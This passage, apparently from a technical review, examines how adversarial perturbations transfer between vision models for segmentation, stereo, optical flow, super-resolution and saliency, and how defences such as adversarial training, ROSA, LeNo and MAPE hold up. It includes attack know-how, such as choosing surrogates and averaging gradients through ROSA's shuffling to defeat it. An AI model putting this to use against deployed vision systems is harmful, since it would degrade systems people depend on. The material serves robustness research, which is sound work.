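Attacks on SAM seem to transfer less well to models that imitate it but derive from it less directly. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) tested perturbations made on one version of SAM against several variants. HQ-SAM, which keeps much of SAM's architecture, was more vulnerable than MobileSAM, a lightweight alternative. The study also tested a few hand-picked images on an online SAM service, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The attack worked for some click points but not others, possibly because the service processes images before segmenting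 them. Both studies attacked the original SAM, and Meta has since released newer versions.

### Shared origins, training data and the form of the output

The next table divides the damage to an unseen model by the damage from an attack made for that model, which puts the different tasks on a common scale. It covers every pair of models in the four experiments that allow this calculation, except in the second row, which covers only AANet's perturbations. For super-resolution, the table compares the typical change in the output.

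| Task and attack | Limit | Share of the white-box damage that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo, one perturbation per scene | 0.02 (largest change) | 5–46% |
| Stereo, one perturbation for all scenes | 0.02 (largest change) | 69–100% |
| Optical flow, one perturbation for all scenes | 0.005 (typical change) | 19–104% |
| Super-resolution, one perturbation per image | 0.031 (largest change) | 15–53% |

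The shares vary widely within each row, and the form of the output can't explain this because all the models in a row produce the same kind of map. In stereo, transfer from AANet to DeepPruner rose from 21% to nearly 100% when the attack changed but the task, networks and limit stayed the same. For salient object detectors under tiny perturbations, the share was only 1–9%, even though a mask is a simpler output than a disparity map.

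Experiments also suggest that adversarial perturbations can transfer across tasks. They transferred between a classifier and a segmentation model, even though the first returns one label and the second returns thousands. The models fine-tuned from SAM also failed under attack, despite having new decoders and new tasks.

A shared origin or similar design predicts transfer better. This fits the results for RAFT and GMA, FlowNet2 and FlowNetC, and SAM and its descendants. ESRGAN and RRDB are a clear counterexample, and so are the two versions of Monodepth if targeted attacks are included. Shared training data seems to matter less, at least in stereo, where perturbations made on KITTI still worked on networks trained on synthetic scenes. This ranking is tentative because no study has varied backbone, data and output separately.

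Some targets are also more fragile than others. Attacks made with any surrogate easily damaged ESRGAN, but almost no surrogate produced attacks that easily damaged SpyNet. This fits the theory of Demontis and colleagues that a target with large gradients is vulnerable whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

None of these experiments included a saliency model. SALICON is built on VGG-16, the classifier that Lu and colleagues found worked best as a surrogate, so an attacker might be able to degrade SALICON's predictions without having a saliency model of their own. An easy test would be to run dispersion reduction on a public copy of VGG-16 and measure any drop in SALICON's CC.

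## Which defences weaken transferred attacks?

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, can greatly weaken transferred attacks on segmentation models, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images by several points. Shuffling pixels or filtering the image before prediction can also help. However, several of these defences fail once the attacker can compute gradients on the defended model, and others have not been tested against such an attacker. For gaze models, the published description of the main experiment omits how the defended models were trained.

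### Two ways to stop a transferred perturbation

A defence can make the target less sensitive to small changes in general, or sensitive to different changes than the surrogate is. In the earlier four-pixel example, the surrogate's gradient was (3, −1, 2, −2) and the target's was (1, −2, −1, −1). The transferred perturbation raised the target's loss by 3ε, and a white-box attack would have raised it by 5ε.

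Suppose one defence halves the target's gradient, so the transferred attack's gain falls to 1.5ε and the white-box attack's gain falls to 2.5ε. Another defence changes the gradient to (1, −1.5, −1.5, 1), whose absolute values still sum to 5. The transferred perturbation now gains ε(1 + 1.5 − 1.5 − 1) = 0, but a white-box attack still gains 5ε. The second defence looks perfect in a transfer test, even though the model is as vulnerable to white-box attacks as it was before.

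This matters even to a developer who worries only about transferred attacks, because an attacker can apply a published defence to their own surrogate. The earlier tests on classifiers showed that this can improve transfer to a defended target.

### Adversarial training on a dense model

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within the budget. For a segmentation model, the aim is to

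minimise over θ the average over training images of max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} (1/N) Σᵤ ℓᵤ(θ, x + δ)

where ℓᵤ is again the cross-entropy at output pixel u. For each batch of images, the developer runs a few steps of PGD on the current model, computes the loss on the altered images with the original label maps, and updates the weights to reduce it. For a gaze model, the human map replaces the labels, on the assumption that people would look at the same places in the altered photograph.

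Each PGD step requires another gradient computation, so training on an image with three steps takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training. Developers therefore use few steps, which may find perturbations much weaker than the strongest possible ones. They also often mix in clean images to limit the loss of clean accuracy. According to *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024), a common baseline uses three PGD steps and batches that are half clean.

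That baseline comes from *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2020), which also introduced DDC-AT, a more elaborate method that uses extra network branches during training. On Cityscapes, DDC-AT's clean mIoU exceeded that of standard adversarial training (SAT) by 2.7 points for PSPNet and 1.9 points for DeepLabV3.

### Adversarially trained gaze models

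Che and colleagues tested SMBEA, their ensemble attack, on adversarially trained versions of the gaze models GazeGAN and SAM-ResNet. The table shows how much CC fell.

| Attack | GazeGAN, 3 batches | GazeGAN, 7 batches | SAM-ResNet, 3 batches | SAM-ResNet, 7 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| Momentum | 0.132 | 0.206 | 0.162 | 0.226 |
| SMBEA | 0.219 | 0.326 | 0.232 | 0.348 |

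With seven batches, SMBEA can use 28 surrogates and 140 steps. If the budget had kept growing as it did over the first five batches, it would have reached about 0.083.

Che and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not defend effectively against SMBEA. After five batches, the two adversarially trained models had lost 0.273 and 0.300, compared with 0.418 for the undefended SALICON. The trained models' losses are large, but they don't show how much the training helped, because there are no results for the same two models without it. Their smaller losses could reflect a modest benefit from the training, or SALICON may be easier to attack.

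The training is a bigger unknown because Che and colleagues don't state which attack produced the training examples, its budget or number of steps, or the defended models' clean CC. They cite Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM paper as evidence that such training works. If they trained on single-step examples, as that paper did, the defence was probably weak.

As in the SALICON test, the surrogates may also have included close relatives of the targets, here undefended versions of the same networks.

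### Adversarially trained segmentation models

Park and colleagues tested transferred attacks on SAT and DDC-AT models. The next table gives mIoU under attacks generated on PSPNet-Res101 and, for comparison, the clean scores of the study's undefended PASCAL VOC models. FSPGD, their own attack, targets intermediate features.

| Target | Undefended, clean | SAT, clean | SAT, PGD | SAT, FSPGD | DDC-AT, clean | DDC-AT, FSPGD |
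|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet-Res50 | 80.22 | 73.53 | 69.25 | 60.37 | 74.00 | 69.63 |
| DeepLabV3-Res50 | 80.18 | 69.69 | 62.27 | 67.02 | 74.25 | 68.63 |
| PSPNet-Res101 | 78.39 | 76.34 | 72.37 | 69.28 | 70.38 | 67.76 |
| DeepLabV3-Res101 | 82.88 | 75.52 | 71.38 | 69.80 | 76.81 | 70.30 |

SAT appears to lower clean accuracy by 2 to 10 points, and DDC-AT by 6 to 8. But PSPNet-Res50 with SAT kept 94% of its clean score under PGD and 82% under FSPGD. When FSPGD attacks were transferred between undefended models with different ResNet backbones, scores fell to between 11 and 22.

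The defended models kept at least two-thirds of their accuracy under FSPGD, so these results are better evidence for the defences than for the attack, although Park and colleagues present them as evidence that FSPGD gets past the defences. FSPGD does more damage than PGD in most cases, though not on DeepLabV3-Res50 with SAT. In the worst case, an attack made on DeepLabV3-Res101 lowered the accuracy of PSPNet-Res101 with SAT from 76.34 to 51.86.

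DDC-AT blocks most transfer from these surrogates but leaves the model very fragile when the attacker has the defended model itself. *SegPGD* (2022) reports direct attacks on the released DDC-AT models. PSPNet scored 18.96 and DeepLabV3 scored 15.23 after 20 steps of PGD, and both fell to about 11 after 100 steps. These copies of the models may differ from those in the transfer tests, but the gap between 11 and nearly 70 is too large for that to be the main cause.

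Using a stronger evaluation, *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) found that DDC-AT was not robust even at a perturbation limit of 2/255, where it still appeared robust against SegPGD. But *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) found that some simple forms of adversarial training did far better than DDC-AT, so this failure does not apply to all adversarial training.

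The choice of training examples also matters. Park and colleagues trained models with ResNet-50 backbones, each on examples from one of five attacks, and tested them with transferred perturbations. Models trained on FSPGD examples scored 53 to 55 under every attack. Models trained on examples from the other four attacks scored 33 to 42 under ordinary attacks and 17 to 28 under FSPGD.

Those low scores are puzzling because undefended ResNet models in the same study scored 53 to 59 under transferred PGD. The training may have sharply reduced clean accuracy, but Park and colleagues don't report clean scores for these models. The benefit of training on FSPGD examples is therefore clear only against FSPGD itself.

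Song and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion with SegTrans, their attack on partial images. They adversarially trained DeepLabV3+, apparently on FGSM and SegPGD examples, and report that its mIoU under attack stayed below 40. They call the effect of the training slight, but SegTrans had reduced the undefended model's mIoU to between 13 and 18, so a score just under 40 would be more than double that.

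They also tried two defences that don't involve attacked images:

- **Pruning** removes some of the network's weights. As the share removed rose from 0 to 90%, accuracy on clean images fell, but accuracy on attacked images hardly changed. With 70% removed, the attacked score was 8.55.
- **Added noise** puts random Gaussian noise on the attacked image in the hope of disrupting the perturbation. Increasing the noise again lowered the clean score without raising the attacked one.

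Song and colleagues say they cannot explain why the defences fail. Pruning may fail because a transferred perturbation never depended on the target's exact weights, so removing some of them need not disrupt it.

The gaze and segmentation results can't be compared directly. SMBEA used up to 28 surrogates and a guide image, and limited the average change, whereas FSPGD used one surrogate and no target output, and limited the largest change to 8/255. The gaze results are also scored by CC and the segmentation results by mIoU. Most importantly, it is unclear whether Che and colleagues' defended models had training comparable to SAT. Running SMBEA and a single-surrogate attack on the same gaze model, with and without documented adversarial training, would answer much of the question.

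### ROSA: shuffle, then restore

The first defence designed for salient object detectors, *ROSA*, exploits the fact that a perturbation depends on its exact arrangement. It works in three stages:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are small regions of similar colour, and randomly shuffle the pixels inside each one. This scrambles the perturbation but mostly preserves the edges of objects.
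2. Run an ordinary detector on the shuffled image.
3. Refine the resulting mask by encouraging nearby pixels of similar colour to have the same label.

The last stage chooses the labels s that minimise

E(s) = Σᵢ a(sᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ b(sᵢ, sⱼ)

where a is the cost of departing from the detector's prediction and b is the cost of giving two similar pixels different labels. Suppose the detector slightly prefers "background" for one pixel, at a cost of 0.4 against 0.6 for "object". If four similar neighbours are labelled "object" and each disagreement costs 0.1, "background" costs 0.8 in total and "object" still costs 0.6. The pixel therefore becomes part of the object.

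The developers fine-tune the whole system on clean images only. They tested it against perturbations made on a detector called DSS and limited to 25 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives the F-measure in per cent on the HKU-IS dataset. Total variation minimisation (TVM) reconstructs a smoother image by reducing differences between neighbouring pixels.

| Detector and images | No defence | ROSA | Smoothing | JPEG | Fewer colour levels | TVM |
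|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSS, clean | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| DSS, attack made on its own backbone | 0.7 | 83.2 | 54.9 | 12.6 | 31.8 | 77.4 |
| DCL, clean | 85.2 | 86.9 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 84.7 | 83.6 |
| DCL, transferred attack | 77.8 | 84.4 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| RFCN, clean | 86.9 | 87.2 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 85.7 | 82.7 |
| RFCN, transferred attack | 76.6 | 85.8 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 78.7 |

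ROSA recovered most of the accuracy lost to transferred attacks without reducing clean accuracy. Shuffling provides nearly all the protection. In a separate test with DSS, the score under attack was 79.1 with shuffling alone, 53.9 with refinement alone, and 82.2 with both.

None of these attacks accounted for the whole defence. The strongest used the gradients of ROSA's own DSS backbone but skipped the shuffling. Gradients can pass back through the shuffling, although *ROSA* argues that they can't because it has no learnable parameters. Shuffling only moves values, so if pixel 1 moves to position 3, the gradient at position 3 belongs to pixel 1. An attacker could average such gradients over many random shuffles, and ROSA's result might then be much worse than 83.2.

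Older detectors that score each region of an image separately also resisted transfer. When perturbations were made on DSS with a perturbation limit of 20, three of these detectors lost about 1 point, while four dense detectors lost between 7 and 30. The region-based models were slower and mostly less accurate on clean images, and *ROSA* does not include attacks made directly on them.

### LeNo: learned noise

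Wang and colleagues designed LeNo as a faster alternative to ROSA. In their tests, ROSA added between 0.27 and 1.02 seconds per image, while LeNo added at most half a millisecond. LeNo adds noise to the features after the network's first layers and learns how strong the noise should be at each position. The noise forms a cross, strongest in the centre, where salient objects usually are. One channel near the output learns to estimate the noise so that the network can compensate for it. Like ROSA, LeNo is trained only on clean images.

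This table shows the F-measure on HKU-IS under PGD, with a limit of 20 and perturbations made on an undefended GateNet. (The version of PiCANet is apparently more accurate than the one in the study's earlier transfer test.)

| Detector | Clean, no defence | Clean, LeNo | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, ROSA | Attacked, LeNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GateNet | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.313 | 0.554 | 0.654 |
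| PiCANet | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| PFSNet | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.694 | 0.772 | 0.829 |

ROSA does much worse on GateNet here than it did on DSS in the original *ROSA* paper, partly because PGD is a stronger attack than the one used in that paper. Under the paper's attack, GateNet scored 0.800 without a defence and 0.921 with ROSA.

A defence can also do more harm than good when an attack barely transfers. Under the *ROSA* attack, PFSNet scored 0.936 with no defence, 0.923 with the LeNo defence and 0.883 with the ROSA defence, because both defences reduce PFSNet's accuracy even without an attack.

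Wang and colleagues generated every perturbation using undefended models, so even the GateNet result is not a white-box test of LeNo. An attacker who included the learned noise when computing gradients might do considerably more damage.

### Cleaning the image before prediction

Smoothing, JPEG compression and TVM are simple forms of input purification, which tries to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the model. Researchers have also used autoencoders and Wiener filters to purify inputs to segmentation models. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* notes that researchers tested these two methods only against limited attacks, and that stronger attacks have broken similar defences for classifiers.

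*MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which covers only classifiers, trains a network to estimate the perturbation in an image and subtract it. The training perturbations come from ten families of classifiers. The method favours switching to a model whose outputs differ from the last one's and avoids using any model too often. It therefore applies the idea behind ensemble attacks, which is to use several different models, to defence.

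The next table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-34 classifier on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class dataset, under the basic iterative method with a limit of 8/255. The "similar copy" has the same architecture and defence as the target but different initial weights.

| Defence | Clean | Attack made on ShuffleNet | Attack made on a similar copy | Full access, including the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 0.03 |
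| Adversarial training | 58.4 | 56.3 | 29.2 | 15.4 |
| TVM | 66.2 | 61.3 | 45.6 | 4.5 |
| MAPE | 74.9 | 70.3 | 54.4 | 0.11 |

MAPE is the best defence against ordinary transfer and lowers clean accuracy by only 1.5 points, but it offers essentially no protection against an attacker with full access. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 18 points and is the only one of these defences to keep more than 5% accuracy against such an attacker. An attacker who reproduces the defence on a surrogate, without using the target, lowers MAPE's accuracy by 16 points more than ordinary transfer does, but by less than an attacker with full access.

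Training on varied perturbations helped. MAPE scored 70.3 against the ShuffleNet attack, while a version of the purifier trained only on perturbations from ResNet-34 scored 64.8. MAPE still protected less well against an unfamiliar kind of surrogate. Its accuracy was 65.4 when the attack came from a vision transformer, even though that attack was much weaker than the ShuffleNet attack against the undefended classifier, whose accuracy it reduced to 39.7.

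Liu and colleagues suggest segmentation as a possible next step. Purifying inputs for a dense model would be harder than for a classifier, because the purifier would have to remove the perturbation without blurring or moving the edges of objects.
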